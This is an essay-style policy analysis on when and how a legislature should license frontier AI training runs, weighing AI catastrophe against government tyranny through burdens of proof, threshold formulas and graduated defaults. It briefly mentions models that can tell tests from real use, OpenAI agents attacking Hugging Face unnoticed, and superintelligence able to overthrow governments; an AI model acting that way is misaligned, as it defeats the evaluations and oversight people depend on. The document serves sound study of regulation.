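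The two dangers only partly exclude each other. AI systems could be obedient enough to watch a population but too unreliable to run a country's defenses or design their own successors. A government could also entrench itself with today's kind of AI and later lose control of a more powerful system.

### How long there is to wait

The value of adopting the law later depends heavily on how soon AI could become capable of causing a catastrophe, and forecasts of that have changed quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated when a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed.

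Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

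Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. They calculate that AI is already speeding up progress there by about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They wrote the update quickly and warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Since one new estimate changed the forecast this much, it could change again.

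In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself so rapidly before 2029 that it surpasses every human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Yet the two agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that society needs a sensible plan in either case. Even a 20 percent chance of something so powerful within about two years should concern a legislature that takes several years to set up an agency.

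The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, holds a view closer to Kokotajlo's. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He also thinks no single current method is more likely than not to let people control it.

These forecasts mostly concern what AI will be able to do, and capable systems might still be safe, so they suggest only a range of values for late adoption. If AI is dangerous and there is a 1 in 3 chance that a law passed next year would come too late to help at all, the value of late adoption falls from 6 to 4. Acting now is then better if there is any chance of repeal. On Erdil's median date, a year's delay might do very little harm. If late adoption were worth 9, waiting would be at least as good as acting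 now, even if repeal were certain. Erdil's view also makes it less likely that one year will settle the question, though a legislature with 14 years could wait more than once.

A short timeline can also make the law harder to repeal, because the government might be using AI to enforce it before a later legislature could abolish the agency. For example, legislators might start with a late-adoption value of 6 and a 50 percent chance of repeal, which makes acting now worth 3.25 and waiting worth 3. If the November forecast leads them to lower the late-adoption value to 5 and the chance of repeal to 10 percent, acting now is worth 2.25 and waiting is worth 2.5. In this case, expecting AI sooner gives them a reason to wait.

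## What a burden of proof is and how high it should be set

Whether legislators should act now or wait depends partly on how likely they think AI is to be dangerous. People who disagree about this often argue instead about who has the burden of proof. Those who fear AI want developers to prove that their models are safe, while those who fear the state want officials to prove that they need more power and will not abuse it. Both demands treat three separate questions as one: who has to find the evidence, who loses if it is inconclusive, and how strong it must be.

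### Who finds the evidence and who loses without it

The legal scholar Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, separates the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. Whoever has the burden of production must research the risk and give the results to the decision maker. The burden of persuasion is the burden of proof in the usual sense, so whoever has it loses if the results are inconclusive. The standard of proof is a separate choice, because a law could put both burdens on a developer and still require only modest evidence.

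Legislators can give the two burdens to different sides. For example, they could make a developer test its model and hand over the results, but let training continue unless the agency shows that the model is dangerous.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put both burdens on the government. The EPA had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, and in practice it needed considerable evidence just to order a manufacturer to run tests. According to Sachs, the EPA restricted five chemicals under this standard in the Act's first 35 years. It had basic toxicity data for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had put on the market. The EU took the opposite approach, under the slogan "No Data, No Market". A company that makes or imports ten tons or more of a chemical there must first supply basic toxicity data.

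The two powers in the example law may need different rules about who bears the burden of proof. A developer applying for a license would naturally have to persuade the agency to grant it. The agency issues stop orders, however, and American administrative law generally puts the burden on whoever proposes an order, unless a statute provides otherwise. The agency would therefore have to justify stopping a run it had already licensed.

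Somebody also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, a question Sachs says writers on strong precaution have rarely discussed. An agency can judge a developer's evidence, but if it also judged whether its own powers were necessary, its burden of proof would mean very little.

### What each side would have to prove

A claim that a model is safe concerns one system, and a developer can make a new case for each license. The example law makes this harder because the agency decides before the model has been trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing the requirement in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs. As the risks grew, they might have to submit a structured argument that a run was "acceptably safe", as the builders and operators of nuclear power plants do. If regulators could not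 be assured that the risk was low enough, the run should not happen.

To show that a power is needed, its supporters have to establish that the danger exists and that a weaker power would not deal with it nearly as well. A developer's failure to prove that its model is safe establishes neither. If nobody knows what a model can do, for instance, compulsory testing might be enough.

A claim that officials will not abuse a power is mostly about people who don't hold office yet. It is separate from the claim that the power is needed, because a power can be both necessary and dangerous. Supporters of the example law often defend it by describing the danger from AI, which doesn't show that officials won't abuse the power. Opponents make the reverse mistake if they treat the risk of abuse as proof that the agency isn't needed.

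### Why nobody can prove safety or good conduct for certain

A model that does something disastrous once in every 1,000 uses, on average, has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without a failure. More tests would reduce that chance but never remove it, and millions of people may use the model in ways that no tester thought of. Test results are even less reliable if a model can distinguish tests from real use. *Position* (2026) argues that evidence about how models behave cannot verify the safety claims that governments now ask for.

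For similar reasons, no one can prove that officials will never abuse a power. A record of good conduct covers only past officials, who may have behaved well because they needed the cooperation of soldiers and clerks whom AI could replace. Today's legislature also cannot guarantee that a later one will keep the limits it sets.

If the law required certainty from both sides, the developer could never train its model and the legislature could never create the agency. This is Sunstein's paradox again, caused as much by the standard of proof as by the burden. The economist Kaivanto (2025) points out in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that demanding scientific evidence that damage "will not occur" means requiring a probability of 100 percent. Kaivanto puts proof beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard in American courts, above 99 percent but below 100.

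Sachs agrees that nobody could meet a standard of zero risk but says strong precaution doesn't require one. A statute could require a company to show that its product poses no substantial risk, that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that it meets safety rules set in advance. A legislature could likewise ask whether the risk of abuse by an agency is low enough, given the safeguards.

People who want stricter control of AI have proposed quite different standards. A 2023 open letter, quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), called for a pause in training the most powerful systems and for safety protocols to ensure that such systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Later in 2023, scientists from China and several Western countries wanted developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction"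 that their systems would not cross certain red lines. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to avoid an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Proof beyond reasonable doubt may be too lenient for extinction, even though it sounds like the strictest of these standards. If each model were allowed a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, 20 such models would together have about an 18 percent chance of causing one. "To regulators' satisfaction" could be stricter or more lenient, depending on the regulator. It is the worst of these standards for someone who fears the state, because a court could hardly ever find that an official had applied it wrongly.

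*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes instead that governments decide how much risk is acceptable and that developers be required to show that their models stay within that limit. This would at least let people see the standard before anyone applies it.

### How to calculate a threshold

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which applies equally well to the example law.

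Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *B* be the net gain from acting if it is real, and *H* the net harm from acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile if the expected gain is larger than the expected harm:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

This is the expected-loss rule solved for the probability. If *B* is 9 and *H* is 1, people should act once the danger is more than 10 percent likely. If *B* and *H* are equal, the threshold is 50 percent.

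Criminal courts set a high threshold because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) derives the same formula for trials. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, *H* is 10 and *B* is 1, so a judge should convict only if guilt is more than about 91 percent likely. In precaution, failing to act is usually the worse mistake, so the threshold is low.

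Günther also argues that the threshold should rise with the severity of the punishment, since a longer sentence does more harm to an innocent person. Different oversight powers should likewise have different standards of proof. Compulsory disclosure does little harm if a model turns out to be safe, so modest evidence of danger is enough to justify it. A legislature should want much stronger evidence before letting the state seize data centers, unless seizure would also prevent far more harm than disclosure would.

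Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice when using the formula. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and half of all dangerous models cause a catastrophe. An analyst can set *p* at 20 percent and halve the value of preventing the catastrophe, or set *p* at 10 percent and use the full value. Using 10 percent and also halving the value would make the danger look half as serious as it is. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that few doctors use the formula, partly because its thresholds are often far from the ones doctors actually follow.

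People can also misread the threshold as a forecast of mistakes. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that a 91 percent threshold for conviction does not mean courts will free ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict. Likewise, an AI agency with a 10 percent threshold would not necessarily be wrong about nine of every ten runs it refused. If most of those runs were 80 percent likely to be dangerous, it would usually be right. Critics therefore could not tell from the number of mistakes alone whether the agency's threshold was too low.

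Legislators also need to know how likely they thought the danger was before they saw the evidence. To reach a threshold of 10 percent, someone who started at 1 percent would need evidence that is 11 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not, while someone who started at 5 percent would need evidence only about twice as likely. Two honest legislators who accept the same standard and the same test results can therefore still vote differently.

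### When the precaution could itself be a catastrophe

People who argue for a low threshold usually assume that *H* is small, because they count only the money and time lost to delay. If the law might help produce a lasting tyranny, *H* can be large even when the chance of tyranny is modest.

The threshold of 10 percent could come from a law that does 1 unit of harm and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that does 10. The law's net benefit is 9 if the danger is real (*B*), and its net harm is 1 if it isn't (*H*). If the law also added a 5 percent chance of a tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, it would do another 0.5 units of expected harm whether or not AI is dangerous. *B* would then fall to 8.5, *H* would rise to 1.5, and the threshold would be 15 percent. With a 40 percent chance of tyranny, *B* and *H* would both be 5 and the threshold would be 50 percent.

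The risk of tyranny raises the threshold more when the law is less effective. If the law had only a 1 in 4 chance of preventing the catastrophe, the threshold would be 40 percent with no risk of tyranny and 60 percent with a 5 percent risk. With a 15 percent risk it would be 100 percent, so no evidence about AI could justify the law. Supporters therefore have to prove both that AI is dangerous and that the agency would work.

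The risk of tyranny may also depend on whether AI is safe. If obedient AI makes a tyranny last longer, the law does more harm when it turns out to be unnecessary, which raises the threshold further.

People who fear the state can use the same formula to decide whether to refuse the agency its powers, with abuse as the danger and refusal as the precaution. Their threshold is also low if refusing does little harm, but refusal may leave people exposed to an AI catastrophe, in which case *H* is large again.

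Suppose both sides use the same formula and agree that each danger is 20 percent likely, but each leaves the other's catastrophe out of *H* and arrives at a threshold of 10 percent. One side will conclude that the legislature must pass the law, and the other that it must reject the law.

### Kaivanto's model

Opponents of strict AI regulation sometimes appeal to an "innovation principle", which a European industry group began promoting in 2013. In its weak form, officials must consider how a policy would affect innovation. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin defend a much stronger form. They draw on the writer Adam Thierer, who thinks people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that the technologies will do serious harm. Kaivanto calls this stronger form a mirror image of the strictest precautionary principle, but argues that the weak forms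 of the two principles are compatible.

Kaivanto's argument uses signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding how to respond to ambiguous evidence. A regulator can make two mistakes, prohibiting something safe or permitting something dangerous. The regulator weighs the cost of each by how likely it is to arise, which gives the ratio

*R* = (1 − *p*) × *H* / (*p* × *B*).

Here *p* is the probability of danger before the next test. If *R* is close to zero, permitting something dangerous is by far the worse prospect, and the regulator should prohibit it whatever the next test is likely to show. If *R* is very large, the regulator should permit it. For values in between, the regulator should wait and monitor, because the evidence could still change the decision.

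*R* equals 1 exactly when *p* equals *H* / (*H* + *B*), so the doctors' threshold falls inside the middle range. Pauker and Kassirer also had a middle range, advising doctors to test a patient only when the disease was too likely to ignore but not likely enough to treat at once.

The width of the middle range depends on how well tests separate safe models from dangerous ones. Suppose test scores follow bell curves, and the average safe and dangerous models are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, the weakest case that Kaivanto plots. Once *R* falls to about 0.6, even a safe model has only a 1 in 100 chance of a result good enough to prevent a ban. If the averages are 2 standard deviations apart, *R* has to fall to about 0.001. In the other direction, *R* has to rise to about 1.6 with the weaker test, or nearly 800 with the stronger one, before even a dangerous model has only a 1 in 100 chance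 of a result bad enough to cause a ban. So when tests are poor, a small difference between the harms of the two mistakes is enough to settle the decision, while good tests make it reasonable to wait for results over a much wider range of *R*.

Making *B* and *H* both a thousand times larger leaves *R* unchanged, so when both mistakes are catastrophic, the seriousness of the stakes doesn't by itself favor caution about either AI or the state. Kaivanto counts any hazard that the precaution creates as one of its costs, and shows that this makes prohibition less likely. But *R* could still be near 1, where the answer depends on the quality of the tests.

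Those tests are poor for frontier AI, and nothing comparable exists for a future government. Small disagreements about which catastrophe is worse can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Kaivanto expects such polarization when people stop trusting the science, with some demanding an end to all restrictions on AI and others wanting to stop its development.

Waiting and monitoring is also safe only if a mistake in the meantime would do limited harm. Kaivanto's example is the regulatory sandbox, a trial that regulators supervise and restrict in length and size. The British medicines regulator has one for AI medical devices. A frontier model is harder to contain because people can use it for many purposes and may be able to run it on their own computers. Kaivanto concludes that such models are ill-suited to sandboxes because nobody can list all the possible uses and work out how much harm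 a mistake would do.

The same difficulty prevents anyone from calculating *R* for the example law with much confidence. The model also requires finite costs. Someone who would accept no chance of tyranny, whatever the benefit, is treating its cost as infinite. If someone else treats extinction the same way, the ratio of the two costs is undefined. Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will contest even finite numbers, and offers the model mainly as a way to reason about regulation.

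### Splitting the burden between developers and governments

Many people would put the burden of proof on developers because developers know more about their models than regulators do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind several proposals, including structured safety arguments and markets in which developers would have to buy compliance services. By the same reasoning, a government should carry the burden of proof for its own conduct, since it knows which licenses it refused and who asked it to refuse them. A developer would then have to provide evidence about its model to get a license, and the agency could keep its powers only if it provided evidence about its decisions.

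The history of chemical regulation gives this argument some support. Under the 1976 Act, companies benefited from what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "strategic ignorance", because research into a product's dangers could only cause them trouble. A company that can't sell its product without data has a reason to collect it, as drug makers do when they pay for clinical trials. An agency that would lose its powers unless it accounted for its decisions would likewise have a reason to keep proper records.

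Secrecy is a problem on both sides. It would be dangerous to publish a full account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence from the public, and the US government would not publish its framework for examining models. An independent body can read secret evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, but the public has to trust that body. A government can meet its burden of proof in private without giving people much protection, as happened when a secret court approved the collection of Americans' phone records for years.

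A party that has to produce evidence may also report only the evidence that helps it. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. A developer that ran 20 independent tests would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one pass, and could leave out the failures. An agency could reduce this problem by requiring developers to register their tests in advance, or by having someone else run them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proves that, even with good design, regulators can make this kind of burden-shifting work for some rules but not for others.

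Governments have the same temptation as developers to hide information, and more ways to do it, since they can classify their records. They are also harder to punish. An agency can refuse a license to a developer that hides its test results, but if the agency hides its reasons, a court or legislature has to overturn its decisions or take away its powers. A government trying to entrench itself may ignore the court or legislature.

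Developers and governments also know less than this argument assumes. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face while it was happening, and today's officials can't know what their successors will do. Access to evidence is therefore a good reason to make someone produce it, but a weaker reason to rule against them when nobody has it. In that case, the decision should depend on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. If a developer or an agency has evidence and refuses to show it, however, the decision maker can reasonably assume that the evidence is unfavorable. That assumption also removes the reward for hiding it.

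Splitting the burden of proof doesn't guarantee a decision, because both sides might fail to meet their part of it. The developer might be unable to show that its next model is safe enough, and the government might be unable to show that the agency will stay within the law. If this happens before the legislature has created the agency, developers keep training without licenses. If it happens afterwards, the developer loses its license, but the agency also loses its powers, so the developer no longer needs a license.

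## Whether a standing default for either side can be defended

If neither the developer nor the government can prove its case, the result depends on the rule in force at the time. Many people would rather have a standing default that decides all such disputes in advance. Lawyers would call this a presumption. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) describes a presumption as a status attached to a claim that shifts the burden of proof. Courts presume that a defendant is innocent, and a legislature could likewise presume either that an untested model is dangerous or that a new state power is.

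A presumption needs a reason behind it, or each side could simply presume that it is right. Three tests help to show whether the reason is good enough:

- Can the other side restate the argument with equal force?
- Does the default survive plausible changes in the evidence? It should not flip with every new forecast, but it should give way to strong proof.
- Who gains by keeping matters uncertain? People who win when nobody knows the answer have little reason to look for it.

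### Developers must show safety

The usual argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they create the danger and profit from it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that they present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had such evidence. It criticizes companies' "responsible scaling" policies, under which a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities as they become more powerful and continues until a test finds a problem. In effect, these policies place the burden of proof on whoever suspects a problem.

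The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a proposal of this kind, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on December 4, 2026. The act would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

The best objection to requiring proof of safety is that, as *Taking control* concedes, "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety." Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have long written structured safety arguments, known as safety cases. But Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". If nobody can meet the standard, the requirement amounts to a ban. A ban might be the right policy, but its supporters should then defend it as a ban. If researchers learn how to make a convincing safety case, the same rule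 will become much less restrictive without being amended.

Like the EU's rule on chemicals, this default rewards companies for finding evidence. At present developers can gain from secrecy. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the lack of openness at many AI labs makes it hard to check safety claims or establish who is liable when something goes wrong. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) the state has created no new liability for harm that AI causes. The paper proposes letting developers choose whether to register their practices with a public authority. Those that registered would be judged against a recognized standard, and those that did not would have to show that their model did not cause a reported harm.

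That would penalize secrecy, but even an innocent developer might struggle to prove that its model played no part in, for example, a cyberattack. It would also do nothing about a disaster that left nobody to sue. Officials could still gain from uncertainty even if developers did not, because the agency has to rely more on its own discretion when less can be proved about safety.

Opponents of the example law can use the main argument against it, since legislators who create a powerful agency also create a risk. Supporters could answer that developers act for profit, while legislators act for voters who can remove them. This difference matters for ordinary abuses of power, but much less for lasting tyranny, where the fear is that voters will lose the ability to remove anyone.

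### Governments must justify coercion

Under the presumption of liberty, people may do as they like unless someone gives a good reason to stop them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) quotes John Stuart Mill, who put the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty", and lists Joel Feinberg, Stanley Benn and John Rawls among the recent philosophers who agree. In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, Gaus (2010) starts from respect for people as free and equal and concludes that coercive laws must be justified to every member of the public. Gaus also accepts that the presumption needs an argument.

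Mattila applies the presumption to AI in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute and now campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Mattila writes that when basic freedoms are at stake, "the burden of proof falls on the interventionist".

The entry *Liberty, Presumption of*, on Libertarianism.org, gives a logical argument for presuming liberty that doesn't depend on valuing freedom. If someone wants to do something and others object, that person could never finish refuting the endless possible objections, while an objector needs to establish only one. The entry concludes that it would make no sense to put the burden of proof on the person who wants to act, and it explains the presumption of innocence in the same way.

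This would be a strong argument if the burden of proof required certainty, but it need not. Drug makers can carry the burden because the law gives them a finite list of trials to run and a standard they can meet. The argument would also favor governments. Officials might abuse the power to license training runs in endless ways, and supporters of the example law could never refute them all, so by the same logic opponents would have to establish one.

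In *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, Brennan and Freiman (2024) argue that a thought experiment of Benn's, which Gaus and many others rely on to defend the presumption, shows at best the trivial point that there is a presumption in favor of liberty when nothing else is at stake. The same would be true of any other concern, such as public safety, if it were the only thing at stake. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018) doubts that any society treats liberty as its default, and points out that American tax authorities confiscate property and leave the owners to prove that they owe nothing.

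The economist F. A. Hayek made a more practical argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there can be no free press if the government controls the printing presses. The same would be true of AI models if people got their news from them. Hayek's argument against the example law is better than the logical one because it explains what people would lose. But he was defending a market in which many owners share power. If three companies owned every frontier model, their customers would get little of the protection such a market offers.

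Even a firm defender of liberty would let the government act against some risks. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg writes that few people would deny that preventing harm to others, or "the unreasonable risk of harm", is always a relevant reason for a prohibition. Strong evidence of danger can therefore rebut the presumption, so it passes the test about changing evidence. How much it protects developers depends on the standard of proof, and Mattila's is fairly modest. Mattila wants campaigners to show that an apocalypse is "plausible rather than merely imaginable". During the interview, Mattila admits that people's growing reliance on ChatGPT makes one of Krueger's scenarios more convincing. A legislator could accept Mattila's presumption and conclude that campaigners had already met the burden.

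The presumption can also favor the people whom AI might harm. In the republican tradition, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived, people are unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, an agency with vague criteria makes developers less free even before it refuses a license. But a company that can expose everyone to a catastrophe without asking also has arbitrary power. If a legislature must justify restricting the company, the company must also justify imposing the risk. Putting the burden only on the government would therefore help developers whenever the evidence was unclear, and developers control much of the evidence.

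### Keep things as they are

Mattila also admits to a "Burkean predisposition", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who distrusted sweeping reform. Existing institutions have survived many problems their designers didn't foresee, and reformers may not understand why they work. It seems wise not to make a change unless someone can show it would be an improvement.

This is good advice for institutions that would otherwise stay much the same. But freezing the law would not freeze the technology.

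Krueger describes how society could also change without a vote. A business that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for a person to decide. Its rivals then have to do the same or fail, so people give up control even if few wanted to. Governments can gain power without a new law too, because better and cheaper models let them watch more people with the powers they already have. So a default in favor of existing law could allow both dangers to grow.

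People who want to keep things as they are may also disagree about what to keep. Krueger would get rid of the giant AI data centers, the newest chips and the means of making them, while leaving consumer electronics alone. This could be called conservative because most people would go on living much as they do now, but it would require governments to dismantle a huge industry. Mattila would preserve the present limits on government and accept whatever changes AI brings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether a rule reverses the burden of proof depends on the status quo. Calling one of these policies the status quo therefore gives it an unjustified advantage.

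Neither the leading companies nor officials have much reason to speed up the debate. While it continues, the companies can extend their lead, and officials can keep stretching older laws, as they did in 2026.

### Put extinction first

Krueger thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the present course. He accepts that things might still turn out well, but asks, "Why would we gamble with our future in this way?" Because extinction is irreversible, some people conclude that preventing it should take priority over everything else.

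If Krueger's estimate is right, the legislature hardly needs a special default, because ordinary weighing of the risks would already favor drastic action. Giving priority to preventing extinction changes the decision mainly when extinction is unlikely, which is also when that priority is hardest to defend. Suppose a law would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million but raise the chance of a lasting worldwide tyranny from 1 percent to 30 percent. A legislature that gave strict priority to preventing extinction would have to pass it. Most people would refuse, which means they accept that the size of the risks matters.

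Estimates of the danger vary widely, and an article in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist collects several. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent, while Yann LeCun thinks the danger is well below 1 percent. Under a strict priority, legislators would do the same thing whoever was right, unless the chance was zero, because the default ignores evidence about the size of the risk.

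Even someone who considered only the risk of extinction would need to know which policy made it less likely. In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a rule that excludes every option with any chance of an outcome worse than a fixed limit. If only extinction is beyond the limit, the rule excludes both unregulated AI and the example law, because a licensed model might still kill everyone. A badly designed law might increase the danger by driving training into secret military projects. Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must eventually pass through superintelligence.

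The argument about recovery also applies to a tyranny that nobody could end. New Humanist warns that AI experts in a future panic could dismiss judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries because "extinction has no appeals process", but people living under a permanent tyranny would have none either. The irreversibility of extinction does not by itself settle whether such a tyranny is possible or whether it would be worse than extinction.

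Under this default, officials would gain the most from uncertainty, because they could always point to some remaining chance of extinction to justify their powers. Krueger recognizes part of this problem. He thinks that if advanced AI were widely available, governments could keep people in charge of it only by watching what everyone did on every computer, which he calls dangerous because it would concentrate power. He proposes eliminating AI chips instead, but the world's governments would still have to make sure nobody was making them in secret.

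### Put tyranny first

The case for the opposite default rests on history. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, and Mao Zedong's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people in China. No AI system has done anything comparable. Supporters of this default argue that if legislators have to guess, they should guess that government power is the greater danger, because it has already caused catastrophes.

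New Humanist adds that fear can "harden law into tyranny", and that laws outlast the panics that produced them. It praises the EU's AI Act for being debated and voted on openly, but notes that the Act has no firm expiry date. It also describes a 2024 report on monitoring the computing power used to train advanced models, which the investor Peter Thiel derided as a plan for totalitarianism. Thiel had a financial reason to object because he has invested in AI companies, but the report itself warned that such a system could "entrench authoritarian regimes".

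The historical argument is weak when a technology is new and has almost no record. In 1944 nuclear weapons had never killed anyone. Frontier AI has been in wide use for about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 20 percent in each of those years, there would still have been a 41 percent chance of having none. The models of 2022 were also much weaker than today's, so their good behavior is poor evidence about future models.

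The record of states is harder to apply than it looks, because it includes many dictatorships that never had an AI agency and many democracies that have licensed medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations for decades without becoming dictatorships. The example law therefore looks much more dangerous when compared with states in general than when compared with licensing agencies in democracies. Neither comparison accounts for a government that can replace its soldiers and officials with machines.

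Supporters of the law can use the same history. If states are so dangerous, giving them very powerful AI would be alarming, and some oversight of what developers build and who may use it could protect against tyranny. Past massacres are a reason to keep a great deal of power away from governments, but they don't show whether the example law would do so.

A legislature that gave priority to preventing tyranny would also have trouble responding to new evidence. It would have to keep rejecting oversight as AI systems became more dangerous, until one of them had a record of harm, and by then it might be too late to act. In the meantime, developers would benefit from any doubt about whether AI had caused an accident.

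### A default that rises with the power

Each of these defaults favors one side across a wide range of cases. A graduated default would make the burden of proof depend on the oversight power in question. Light duties such as disclosure would apply unless someone showed that they did harm. Powers to stop a training run, seize a data center or monitor private computing would need stronger evidence the more they intruded on people and the harder they were to undo.

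According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agricultural economist Alan Randall suggested a general form for rules like this: if there is evidence stronger than *E* that an activity poses a threat more serious than *T*, people should use a remedy more potent than *R*. Randall also thought a remedy should both protect people and produce more evidence about the threat. The more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the less evidence should be required before people use it. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, which may give little protection by itself but helps legislators find out whether they need anything stronger.

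Some US states already have the weakest powers on such a scale. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at frontier developers. Senate negotiators have considered a much stronger federal power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If Congress removed the state reporting duties without replacing them, the federal government would lose some of the evidence it needs to use its new power well.

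The graduated default is mostly a way of weighing harms and benefits rather than a real asymmetry. The threshold formula already requires stronger evidence for a power that would do more harm if it turned out to be unnecessary, and an economist would count the evidence that disclosure produces as one more benefit. The graduated default doesn't make liberty more important than safety in principle, or the reverse.

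A default that depends on the gravity of each power still has two practical advantages over a fresh calculation each time. Legislators only have to rank the powers, and people who disagree completely about the chance of extinction can usually agree that seizing a data center is a graver step than asking for a report. Legislators can also agree on the ranking in advance, when no official is trying to justify a decision already made. The ranking is likely to stay the same when new forecasts about AI appear, even if the evidence for using each power changes.

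People who fear AI can apply a version of the graduated default to developers. Small training runs would go ahead unless someone showed they were dangerous, and developers would need stronger evidence of safety for riskier or less reversible activities. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download would need very strong evidence, since nobody can recall the copies. A legislature could apply both versions in most cases. Developers of modest systems, for example, would only have to report what they do. The two versions conflict over the most capable models, because the developer needs strong evidence to proceed and the agency needs strong evidence to stop it. If neither has such evidence, the graduated default does not settle the matter, and the legislature has to compare the two catastrophes directly.

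The defence of such a default also depends on disclosure being as harmless as it looks. Reports to the government could leak dangerous knowledge or show officials which companies to pressure. People who fear the state may suspect, with some grounds, that a reporting duty is just the first stage of something larger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* openly suggests that its staged scheme could end in approval by regulators, as with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. If the legislature had to find new evidence and vote again for each stage, an agency could not advance to the next one just because it had existed for a few years.

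### Three steps of the example law

Suppose the example law has three steps: a developer reports a planned run, applies for a license and remains subject to a stop order. The graduated default would treat these steps differently.

| Step | If nobody proves anything | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Report the planned run | The developer must report | Evidence that reporting does more harm than good |
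| License the run | The run may start | Specific evidence of serious danger that a weaker measure would not deal with |
| Stop the run | The run continues | Credible signs of danger for a stop of a few days, and much stronger evidence for a long one |

Reporting is the easiest step to justify. Large training runs take a lot of money and planning, and companies already assess the risks as part of that planning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that sharing the assessment with a government would therefore add little burden. A company that objected would need a stronger reason than inconvenience, such as officials having leaked earlier reports.

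Under the example law, a developer may not start until the agency agrees. The graduated default reverses that rule for licenses. The legislature could keep the stricter rule for the very largest runs if it had strong evidence that they were dangerous. But as long as nobody knows how to demonstrate safety, requiring proof of it would in effect ban those runs, so the legislature should have enough evidence to justify a ban before it keeps the rule.

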